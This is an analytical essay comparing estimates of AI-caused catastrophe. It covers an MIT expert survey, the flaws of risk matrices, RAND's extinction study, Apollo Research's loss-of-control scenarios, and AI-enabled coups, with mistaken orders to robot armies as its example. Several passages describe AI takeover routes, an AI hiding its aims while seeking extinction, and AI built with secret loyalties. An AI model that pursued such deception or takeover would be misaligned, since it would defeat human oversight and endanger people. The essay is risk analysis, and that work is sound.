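MIT FutureTech also plots expected severity against the chance of at least substantial harm. That chance is 50% for the first risk and 55% for the second, so the second would look slightly worse on the chart even though it cannot become a catastrophe. The two axes are also not independent, because expected severity already includes likelihood.

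### The ranking

Under business as usual, these five risks had the highest expected severity. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Expected severity | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9% to 26.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1% to 27.5% |
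| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1% to 24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9% to 18.1% |

Only 0.05 points separate first place from fifth, so the order within the five means very little. The ranking also depends on the measure. AI misalignment had about a 17% chance of catastrophe, higher than that of false information, but its expected severity was too low for the top five. Ranking by the third column is better for readers mainly interested in catastrophes.

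In the main result, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a convenient reference level rather than an objective threshold, and they warn that small changes to the severity scale could move some risks across it. The range for false information already includes values above and below 10%.

Mitigation lowered every score. The chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%, as it did for dangerous capabilities. After mitigation, environmental harm was also at 12%, and inequality and power centralisation were at 11%. Competitive dynamics had the largest relative drop among the top five, to 7%. No risk was below 5%. Saeri and colleagues could not tell whether the larger drops meant that experts thought those problems were easier to fix, or only that higher scores can fall further.

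The experts also chose the three risks that most concerned them. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, selected by 26.8% of the panel. All the experts answered this question, but they gave probabilities only for risks in their own fields, and only 84 listed weapons and cyberattacks as a field of expertise.

### Whether eighteen 10% risks make a catastrophe likely

If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of avoiding all 18 would be 0.9^18, or about 15%, and the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. The experts put most of the 18 risks above 10%, so the same calculation with their figures would give a higher chance.

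Saeri and colleagues warn against this conclusion. They did not ask about the combined chance, and they expect the outcomes to be correlated. One reason is that a single event can belong to several categories, like the invented war that fell under four headings of Turchin and Denkenberger's grid. Another is that the same conditions, such as faster AI progress or hostility between states, could make many of these disasters more likely.

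Overlap can lower the total a great deal. If the 18 categories formed six groups of three, and the three in each group always happened together, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 47% instead of 85%. If every catastrophe came from dangerous capabilities, and the other categories only described parts of the same events, the chance would be 21.5%, the lowest total consistent with the experts' figure for dangerous capabilities.

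The 85% figure is too high because of overlap, but even the minimum is more than one chance in five of a catastrophe by 2030. Whether to believe that depends on what the experts counted as a catastrophe and how good they are at estimating probabilities.

### Deaths and dollars on one level

The MIT scale puts $100 billion in losses on the same level as a million deaths, which works out to $100,000 per death. This figure is a side effect of putting ten kinds of harm on one five-level scale, and the team did not propose it as the value of a life. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the problem, giving the example of a permanent authoritarian regime, which is in the catastrophic level but might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

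The financial threshold is much easier to reach. The team set it at $10 billion in a trial with six experts, then raised it to $100 billion because some risks were already causing more than $10 billion in damage each year. At least one panellist thought this was still too low. "Cyber attacks already cause more economic damage per year than the catastrophic rating", this expert wrote, using a figure of $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over the five years. The same argument appears in another comment about financial scams that use AI.

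On that reading, a catastrophe can be a steady loss to criminals that has already begun. An expert who believes this should give a catastrophe from cyberattacks a probability near 100%, while one who pictures a million deaths might give it 1%. If 17 of the 84 experts had chosen 100% and the other 67 had chosen 1%, the average would have matched the published 21%. This split is invented, but Saeri and colleagues do report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are.

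After Slattery (2026), one of the study's authors, announced the results on a discussion forum, Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of only AI. If they hardly changed, he suggested, AI might not have increased the risks, and people might associate the risks with AI simply because it is becoming part of almost everything. The study has no comparison figures that could settle this. One panellist had also asked whether "harm" meant all harm involving AI or only the harm beyond what would happen without it.

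The objection is strong for fraud and cybercrime, which would be expensive without AI, but weak for a robot army, which would need AI to choose its own targets.

A better design would use separate questions for deaths and money. *Democratising Risk*, a book chapter on how researchers study existential risk, argues more generally that scholars should openly acknowledge the moral and empirical assumptions in their analyses. An exchange rate between lives and dollars is a moral assumption, and most readers of the headline figure will not know it includes one.

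### Where the command error is in the ratings

The 12% figure for weapons and cyberattacks under mitigation also covers lone criminals with ordinary AI tools, so it is probably broader than a defence ministry would want. Saeri and colleagues list this breadth as a limitation. They accepted it because the experts already had to rate 24 risks in two scenarios, along with who was vulnerable and who was responsible.

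It isn't clear that the weapons category even includes the command error. Saeri and colleagues say the category covers people who deliberately use or misuse AI. Harm that could happen through misuse, misalignment or accident alike belongs under dangerous capabilities. By that rule, a mistaken order that nobody meant to cause harm fits better under dangerous capabilities, although an expert who read only the words "Lethal Autonomous Weapons" in the weapons category's description might well have counted it there.

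If some experts did include the command error, the 12% would be at most an upper limit on its probability. A chance of 5% or of 0.0001% would fit the published result equally well. Most of the 12% presumably comes from other dangers, since no robot army exists and the period ends in 2030.

The figure can't be converted into one of Turchin and Denkenberger's colours either. Their bands are for extinction within a century, and their 1% conversion starts at a billion deaths. The MIT figure covers five years and starts at a million deaths or $100 billion. If a 12% chance stayed the same in every five-year period, the chance of at least one such event over a century would be about 92%, but because the threshold is fairly low, that is almost no guide to the chance of extinction.

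### Whether experts can estimate such probabilities

Saeri and colleagues concede that their experts specialise in AI risk and do not have a record of accurate forecasts. Research on long-range forecasting has found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a good forecasting record. Of the 826 people the team can trace through invitations and referrals, 163 completed the survey, and these volunteers may be more worried about AI risk than other experts. Each also rated only the risks in their own fields, where they may be especially concerned.

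They argue that a general forecaster would not know enough to distinguish between 24 technical categories. This seems a fair defence of the ranking, since a tendency to exaggerate would distort the order less if it affected every category about equally. It is a weaker defence of the claim that 18 risks are above 10%, because general exaggeration could push many of them over that threshold.

They also write that the results are broadly consistent with estimates from forecasting platforms, to within an order of magnitude. The support for this is thin, because the forecasts use different thresholds and so don't show whether the MIT experts were right about a million deaths. The forecasting question they cite is about AI causing 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. Forecasting tournaments produced much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but used a threshold of 800 million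 deaths.

They also cite a tournament in which forecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%, which rates as orange on Turchin and Denkenberger's scale.

### Comparing the methods

The MIT study used a structured method, as earlier reviewers had recommended. In *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) examined 66 sources that estimated the chance of human extinction, the collapse of civilisation or related disasters. They found that 45% of the sources, including every one on AI, relied at least partly on opinion with no direct link to data or a model. They recommended more structured methods, such as Delphi, for AI in particular.

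They rated each method on its rigour, how well it handles uncertainty, how easily a small research group could use it, and how useful its results are for policy. The table gives their ratings for five of the ten methods. A Bayesian network is a diagram like a fault tree that can also show how one part's failure changes the chance that another fails.

| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
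|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Simple survey of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Delphi and similar methods | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Fault tree | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian network | Medium to high | High | Low | Medium |

Turchin's 1% for an accidental drone attack on all of humanity is closest to the first row, and the MIT study belongs in the third. Bayesian networks, in the last row, may be the most promising method for a command error, because the risk depends heavily on whether one fault can disable both the checks and the recall. As of 2020, nobody had applied one directly to existential risk. The method would still need numbers for how one failure affects another, which are hard to get because no such army exists.

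More structure doesn't guarantee agreement. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that influenza research could start a pandemic, which used the same simple model but differed by more than seven orders of magnitude. Turchin and Denkenberger's scale covers exactly seven orders of magnitude from the top of red to the bottom of green, so the two estimates would fall in different colour bands even though the bands are very wide.

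The organisers of a Delphi study may choose experts who already agree with one another, and some participants may give up a minority opinion so that the group can reach a consensus. Discussion can also drive people towards opposite extremes. For severity, Saeri and colleagues reduced the pressure to agree by reporting the whole spread of the points and setting no target for consensus.

How the interviewer asks the question can matter as much as the method. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished study in which David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people, and they disputed that it could ever happen. When he challenged them to give a fundamental reason why it was impossible and to describe what such a disease would have to be like, only one still called it impossible, arguing that public health measures would always be good enough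 to stop it. Officers who dismiss the idea of a runaway robot army might also reconsider if asked what would prevent one order from reaching every machine.

Beard and colleagues also recommend the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's practice of reporting how likely something is separately from how confident its authors are. A reviewer could write that extinction through a command error is very unlikely, but that confidence in this estimate is low. Turchin and Denkenberger's colours cannot show the level of confidence.

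### The faults of risk matrices

Many organisations score dangers with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side, severity on the other and a priority in each box. Cox (2008) examined the mathematics of these matrices in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* and found that a typical matrix can correctly and clearly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of risks, in some cases less than 10%. Turchin and Denkenberger cite his paper as a criticism of the Torino scale, but their own second table is also a matrix.

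Very different risks can end up in the same box. On the colour scale, a 0.11% chance of extinction and a 9% chance are both orange, although the second is more than 80 times as high.

A matrix can also rank two risks in the wrong order. For example, a simple matrix might rate a likelihood of 10% or more as "high" and a death toll of a million or more as "high". Risks with two high ratings are red, those with one are orange and those with none are yellow. A robot-army accident with a 9% chance of killing 900,000 people would then be yellow, ranking below an orange accident with an 11% chance of killing 1,000. But the first would kill 81,000 people on average, compared with 110 for the second.

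Such errors are most common when the more likely events are less severe. Cox found that matrices can then be "worse than useless", because they lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Eight to Late (2009), a blog that explains his argument, notes that this pattern is quite common in practice. It almost certainly applies to command errors, because armies will send many wrong orders that harm few people or none, and very few that could kill a million.

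Colours are also a poor guide to spending. Cutting a risk from 5% to 0.5% leaves it orange, while cutting another from 0.11% to 0.09% turns it yellow. An official with a target of fewer orange risks would choose the second cut, although the first lowers the probability by more than 200 times as much.

Severity ratings are subjective too, because a danger can have many possible outcomes. One reviewer might rate a command error by its most likely result, a few deaths, while another rates it by the worst result that seems possible. Cox warns that two users can give opposite ratings to the same risk. The MIT method avoids this problem by letting an expert divide the points between the likely result and the worst one. However, averaging the points into a single number loses some of that benefit.

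### When a number is worth having

Seth Baum, one of the two researchers who drew the early fault tree for AI catastrophe, replied to Beard, Rowe and Fox in 2020. In the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of his paper, *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, he argues that nobody can estimate the probability of an existential catastrophe without also studying severity. An event counts as an existential catastrophe only if its harm passes some minimum, so researchers have to study its aftermath. Beard and colleagues had set the minimum at the collapse of civilisation, but most of the studies they reviewed never estimated the chance of passing it. Wrong commands to robot armies raise the same problem, because the probability of a wrong order is much easier to study than the probability that civilisation would recover.

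Baum also noticed that the methods rated highest for quality were the hardest to use, and concluded that there are no shortcuts. Beard, Rowe and Fox replied in a further paper, which is summarised in a forum post titled *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*. They accept that rigour and ease of use tend to conflict, but argue that researchers could easily improve on both. The original review supports this, since it found that many authors had not explained their reasoning or stated their uncertainty, which takes little extra effort. Beard, Rowe and Fox also raise concerns about definitions, because a term such as "existential catastrophe" can include a value judgement.

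Baum's most practical argument is that a number matters only if it could change a decision. If a measure reduces a risk and has no disadvantages, it is worth taking however large the risk is. An army that could give its recall signal a separate communications system at almost no cost would not need to know whether the accident was rated yellow or orange. But if the new system also gave intruders another way to shut the force down during a war, the army would need to estimate and compare the chances of a runaway attack and a break-in.

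## Comparing the command error with other routes to catastrophe

A government that can afford only one safeguard needs some idea of how a wrong command to a robot army compares with an engineered pandemic, a coup or an AI that escapes control. Popular accounts often have no category for the command error. In September 2026, after Anthropic researchers warned publicly that AI could destroy humanity, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reduced the experts' worries to two broad paths, in which people either turn extremely powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. A command error fits neither path well, because people have built a weapon but do not mean to use it on the victims, and the machines may be carrying out the command exactly as given.

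### RAND's attempt to rule out extinction

In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Michael Vermeer, the physical scientist who proposed the project, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and all three began as sceptics. Their hypothesis was that people are too adaptable, numerous and widely spread for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", and they tried to disprove it. They considered only whether an AI could kill everyone and set aside whether it would want to. A collapse of civilisation with survivors did not count as extinction.

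They tested three routes:

- **Nuclear war.** An AI that somehow launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads would cause a cataclysm but probably not extinction. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or to contaminate all farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.
- **Pathogens.** The team judged this a plausible extinction threat. But a disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. An AI would also have to reach the communities that isolated themselves.
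- **Changes to the climate.** Ordinary global warming would leave somewhere to live, if only near the poles. A vast and secret industrial effort to heat the planet by other means could, in principle, leave nowhere.

The analysis therefore weakened the hypothesis. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard for an AI to bring about, though not impossible. His most important sentence for the command error is "None of our AI-initiated extinction scenarios could happen by accident." The team thought that to cause extinction, an AI would have to adopt it as a goal, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after the society that supported it had collapsed.

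A robot army given a disastrous order would already have some of these. Its owners would have supplied the weapons, and the order could supply the goal, as in Turchin's scenario of drones that someone accidentally tells to attack all humans. The army would have less need to hide if its attack were too fast to stop, although killing everyone would surely take long enough for people to notice. Operating without people looks like the biggest obstacle, because they provide the power, spare parts and ammunition that drones need. Automated factories and repair depots would remove that obstacle.

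RAND did not examine drones, so the study is only indirect evidence about Turchin's scenario. It is more relevant to a wrong order that starts a nuclear war. If some people would survive even the use of every nuclear weapon in the world, such an order could cause a global catastrophe but would be unlikely to cause human extinction.

A reassuring finding about extinction does not rule out lesser catastrophes. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that AI could still cause considerable devastation if people programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions. A robot army is designed to have that access and to make decisions.

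### The objections to RAND's study

The Existential Risk Observatory (2025), in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, objected that an AI far more intelligent than people would have no reason to keep to three routes, and that RAND's researchers had in effect tried to predict its plans. That seems right, and it limits what anyone can conclude from the study, because failure with three methods is weak evidence about a fourth. But the Observatory did not describe a fourth. A commenter complained about the missing example, and the complaint is fair because one convincing scenario would refute RAND's hypothesis.

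The Observatory's more important objection is that RAND asked about the wrong step, because conquerors seldom need to kill everybody. In 1940 the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI could take control in the same way, or by manipulating or hiring people, and could then bring about extinction slowly.

The best reply, from the same commenter, was that RAND had deliberately limited the study to methods that could kill everyone, and losing control to an AI does not make nuclear weapons any more capable of that. The Observatory answered that control does make killing easier, since a ruler can order one part of a population to kill the rest and can take as long as necessary.

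I find it hard to see this as a dispute about RAND's calculations.

Both sides could accept the same figures for warheads and survivors and still disagree about whether to study the takeover or the killing. The Observatory has the stronger argument for an AI with lasting goals, but its argument is weak for a command error, because nobody is pursuing a goal once the machines stop. The comparison with Rotterdam even supports the other side. The Dutch could surrender to an enemy that wanted to rule them, but machines acting on a mistaken order might not recognise a surrender, so the killing could go on after resistance had ended.

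RAND has since looked at slower losses of control. Its *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes how Benjamin Boudreaux and the mathematician Alvin Moon modelled the way AI could erode people's ability to make their own decisions. It would be a small example of this if officers at a headquarters stopped questioning their software, and wrong commands would then probably go unnoticed.

### War beside dictatorship and decay

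Samuel Martin's *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, compares a wider set of dangers. It covers catastrophes that follow from human decisions about very powerful AI and leaves out those in which the AI turns against its operators. Severity here means the chance that a scenario would become an existential catastrophe if it happened.

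| Category | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| War | Moderate | High |
| Lasting totalitarianism | Low | Moderate to high |
| Decay, in which society becomes steadily more fragile | High | Low to moderate |
| Futures far worse than they could be, without an obvious disaster | Not rated | Not rated |

Martin concludes that war is the biggest threat. Wars have often shown how destructive a new technology can be, and it is fairly clear how particular uses of AI could start or worsen one. Totalitarian states have been rare, and most forms of decay lack an obvious path to existential catastrophe.

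Martin describes the underlying scores as initial intuitions, meant to show which scenarios deserve more research. A high rating for war is also weak evidence about any single way of starting one. Most of the individual war scenarios are "highly conjunctive", meaning that many things have to go wrong together, as in the six-step chain for a command error.

The story closest to a command error is "Catalytic Conflict", in which a Russian AI monitoring system malfunctions during a military exercise and raises a false alarm. NATO strikes first, and the war escalates to tactical nuclear weapons. As in the flash-war story by Hendrycks and colleagues, the failure is a false warning rather than a wrong order.

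Martin's sorting rules give an odd result for the command error. If AI-driven weapons wipe out humanity, the disaster belongs under war if it happens in a war and under decay otherwise. A mistaken order that killed everyone before anybody fought back would therefore fall under decay, the category with the lowest severity rating. If a neighbour retaliated, the same order would fall under war, which has the highest.

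Martin expects bioweapons and cyberattacks to come first, and autonomous drones and automated command systems to take more than five years, partly because armies buy equipment slowly. Drones have since developed quickly, as the Swedish strike in 2026 showed. But the command error requires both autonomous drones and automated command of a large force, which does not exist yet.

### Twelve scenarios on one chart

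Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, tried to replace intuition with a common measure. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI. Only 12 were concrete enough to estimate the economic cost. They plotted these 12 by severity (how many people suffer and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt).

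Their only war scenario begins when an AI misreads Chinese manoeuvres and launches drones that jam signals. China responds, other countries in the region deploy autonomous defences with little oversight, and skirmishes become common. The table shows where this scenario ranks among some of the others. The researchers' formula scores each one from 0 to 100.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Score |
|---|---|---|
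| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion | 100 |
| Pandemic that kills about 30% of humanity | $120 trillion | 96 |
| Decades of economic disruption | $16.7 trillion | 90 |
| War in Asia | $5.5 trillion | 86 |
| Long blackouts in Europe and the United States | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
| Theft by an AI that hacks financial systems | $3 billion | 64 |

War ranks ninth of the 12 by cost. The scale is logarithmic, so a score of 86 represents about a hundredth of the harm of a score of 100. The $5.5 trillion is the midpoint of two estimates for a conflict over Taiwan, and both include only lost trade, not the direct costs of the fighting. For the pandemic, Stix and colleagues valued each life at $50,000. If a war killed 2 billion people, the same value per life would add $100 trillion to its cost and move war from ninth to sixth.

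A more basic problem is that they could not estimate persistence separately, so they used the same cost for both axes. Every scenario therefore lies on a diagonal line, and the chart shows only one measurement. They consider the two axes roughly equivalent for these scenarios, but the two could differ greatly for a robot army. An attack might kill a million people and end within a day, while a bloodless dictatorship might last for centuries.

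The researchers did not estimate how likely any scenario was. They call the war "bounded" because people could eventually contain it, though at great cost. This is their middle category, between minor deviations and irreversible outcomes.

A command error becomes a loss of control only if the order cannot be recalled. Stix and colleagues argue that loss of control could also result from "pure malfunctions", which might still occur even if researchers solved alignment, the problem of giving AI the right goals. They advise giving an AI only the access and permissions its task requires, especially in high-stakes settings such as the military. For a robot army, that would include limiting how many machines an order can reach.

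### What researchers expected in 2020

Neither Martin's table nor Apollo's chart compares the odds of war with those of an AI takeover. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett had asked for a similar comparison in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020 they sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They asked respondents to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability between five scenarios and "other".

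The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five, including war, and 20% for "other". These figures assume that the catastrophe has happened. If the chance of a catastrophe this century were 10%, a figure invented for illustration, the chance of one caused by war would be a little over 1%, and wrong commands would account for some unknown part of that.

Respondents disagreed strongly, even though the medians were similar. Every scenario received 70% or more from at least one respondent, while 77% of respondents gave at least one scenario 5% or less. They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The survey is better evidence that researchers had not agreed on a ranking than that the scenarios were equally likely.

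The survey's choice of scenarios probably affected the totals as well. Three of the five scenarios involved AI systems taking control of the future, and together they had a median of 50%, while war was a single scenario. If the survey had listed deliberate wars, false alarms and wrong commands separately, respondents might have given war a higher total.

The definitions also affect which category a command error would fall under. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* limits its war entry to catastrophes whose immediate cause is deliberate human action. A wrong order that led a rival to fire nuclear weapons would count as war, but a robot force killing everyone by mistake would have to go under "other".

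Later figures do not settle how the command error compares with other routes to catastrophe. AI Impacts, a research group, reports that the median machine learning researcher in a large survey put the chance of extinction from human-level AI at 5% to 10%, but this estimate covers all routes combined. The group's list of scenarios mentions "cataclysmic accidents" from mistaken use. The 2026 MIT study rated weapons and misalignment separately, but over five years and with a much lower threshold than extinction.

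### An army that obeys too well

A robot army could also be dangerous when it carries out its orders correctly. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power. People who attempt a coup have always needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, and some of them refuse. Machines could do the same work without refusing, particularly if their makers had built in loyalty to one leader, openly or in secret, or if only a few people had access to the best systems.

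Reducing errors does not reduce the risk that someone uses a robot army to seize power. Suppose engineers improve the army's software so that it misreads one order in a million instead of one in a thousand. Accidents would become much rarer, but the army would already have understood an order to occupy parliament 99.9% of the time. Reliability could also raise the risk, because a government is more likely to replace its soldiers with machines that work.

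Some safeguards help with both dangers, and it often depends on who holds them.

| Measure | Against a mistaken order | Against a coup by the commander |
|---|---|---|
| Software that understands orders better | Helps | Does not help |
| A recall signal that only the commander can send | Helps | Does not help |
| A recall signal that a court or parliament can also send | Helps | Helps if the machines obey it |
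| A limit on how many machines one person can command | Helps | Helps unless the commander can lift it |
| Machines that refuse plainly unlawful orders | Helps with some mistakes | Helps unless someone has altered their loyalty |

Harm from a coup could also last longer than harm from a command error, because the people in charge would want to keep the new arrangement. Almost everyone, including the army's owners, would want a mistaken attack to stop. If the coup grew into a permanent world dictatorship, a review that counts only deaths would rank it too low.

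A coup may also make an AI takeover more likely. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points out that plotters would have to trust their AI systems and could not easily have other people check those systems, which would give misaligned ones a chance to take over. If that is right, a reviewer cannot treat coups and AI takeovers as unrelated risks.

### Which entry gets the probability

The same problem arises when a command error starts a nuclear war. RAND's 2024 assessment lists AI and nuclear war as separate hazards, and such a war could belong to either. Maas and colleagues consider nuclear escalation the more plausible way for military AI to cause a global catastrophe, so these overlapping cases could be a large part of the total.

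The percentages in this example are invented and cover one century. A nuclear war unrelated to robot armies has a 9% chance, a command error that starts a nuclear war has a 1% chance, and a command error that causes a global catastrophe without a nuclear war has a 0.5% chance. At most one of these can happen in the example, so the total chance is 10.5%.

| How the reviewers count the shared wars | Under AI | Under nuclear war | Total |
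|---|---|---|---|
| By what started them | 1.5% | 9% | 10.5% |
| By what killed people | 0.5% | 10% | 10.5% |
| Under both | 1.5% | 10% | 11.5% |
| Under neither | 0.5% | 9% | 9.5% |

Counting the wars twice makes the total too high, and leaving them out makes it too low. They are easily left out when different teams write the two entries and each assumes the other has covered the overlap. In this example neither mistake changes the total much, but the figure for AI is three times as high in some rows as in others. A reader who wants to know how dangerous robot armies are will look at that figure.

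Clarke and colleagues told respondents to leave out of "misuse" any case that already belonged under war, so that the two categories did not overlap. They also counted a war as an AI catastrophe only if it would not have become a catastrophe without developments in AI. The second rule is harder to apply than it looks. If two states were about to fight anyway and a mistaken order started the war a week early, the order caused the first deaths but perhaps not the catastrophe.

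It is right to count the shared 1% twice when estimating how much risk each remedy would remove on its own. Preventing every command error would remove 1.5 percentage points, and abolishing nuclear weapons would remove 10. Those add up to 11.5, more than the whole risk, because either measure would prevent nuclear wars started by command errors. If nuclear weapons had already been abolished, preventing command errors would remove only 0.5 points, assuming that any wars the errors still started stayed below the threshold.

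Robot armies can also add to the danger without any wrong command. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that discussions of existential risk should cover AI systems well below human level, including those that already existed. If a robot force on the border makes a nervous rival quicker to use nuclear weapons, and this raises the 9% chance of nuclear war to 10%, the force adds as much risk as command errors do by starting nuclear wars. An entry for wrong commands would leave out this added risk. A risk factor has no probability of its own, so the reviewer has to estimate the risk of war with the robot army and without it.

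### Five ways to order the same dangers

Reviewers who agree on every number can still rank dangers differently because they care about different things. The figures below are again invented. For now, the death toll from a wrong command excludes deaths in any nuclear war that follows.

| | Wrong command | Coup with a robot army | Engineered pandemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance this century | 5% | 2% | 1% |
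| Average deaths if it happens | 100,000 | 10 million | 500 million |
| Earliest plausible year | 2035 | 2032 | 2027 |
| Researchers working on it | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Cost of halving the chance | $1 billion | $20 billion | $10 billion |

The wrong command ranks first by likelihood, neglect and ease of prevention, while the pandemic ranks first by severity and timing. Because the top risk depends almost entirely on the criterion, there is good reason for a review to state its criterion before it shows a ranking.

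Each criterion can mislead on its own. Ranking by likelihood favours small accidents, while ranking by severity favours disasters that may be close to impossible. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* gives priority to more urgent harms, which makes sense when delay is harmful, but a distant danger can also need early action. Researchers may have neglected a danger because they overlooked it, or because they looked at it briefly and saw little to worry about.

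A better method combines the criteria by estimating how many deaths a given sum would prevent. Halving the chance of a wrong command costs the least, at $1 billion, but saves only 2,500 lives on average. If the benefit grows in proportion to the spending, the same sum would save 5,000 lives if the government spent it on preventing a coup and 250,000 if it went to preventing a pandemic.

That result depends on how a reviewer classifies nuclear wars started by wrong commands. If one wrong command in 100 starts a nuclear war that kills a billion people, the average death toll per wrong command rises from 100,000 to about 10 million. Halving the chance of a wrong command would then save roughly 250,000 lives for $1 billion, the same as for the pandemic. The command error would rank joint first if the reviewer counted those wars under "AI", but last if the reviewer counted them under "nuclear".

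Some measures are worth taking under either method. Vermeer recommends fewer nuclear weapons and better pandemic surveillance, since both lower the risk of extinction whether or not AI is involved. Fewer nuclear weapons would also limit the damage if a robot army's mistake started a war.
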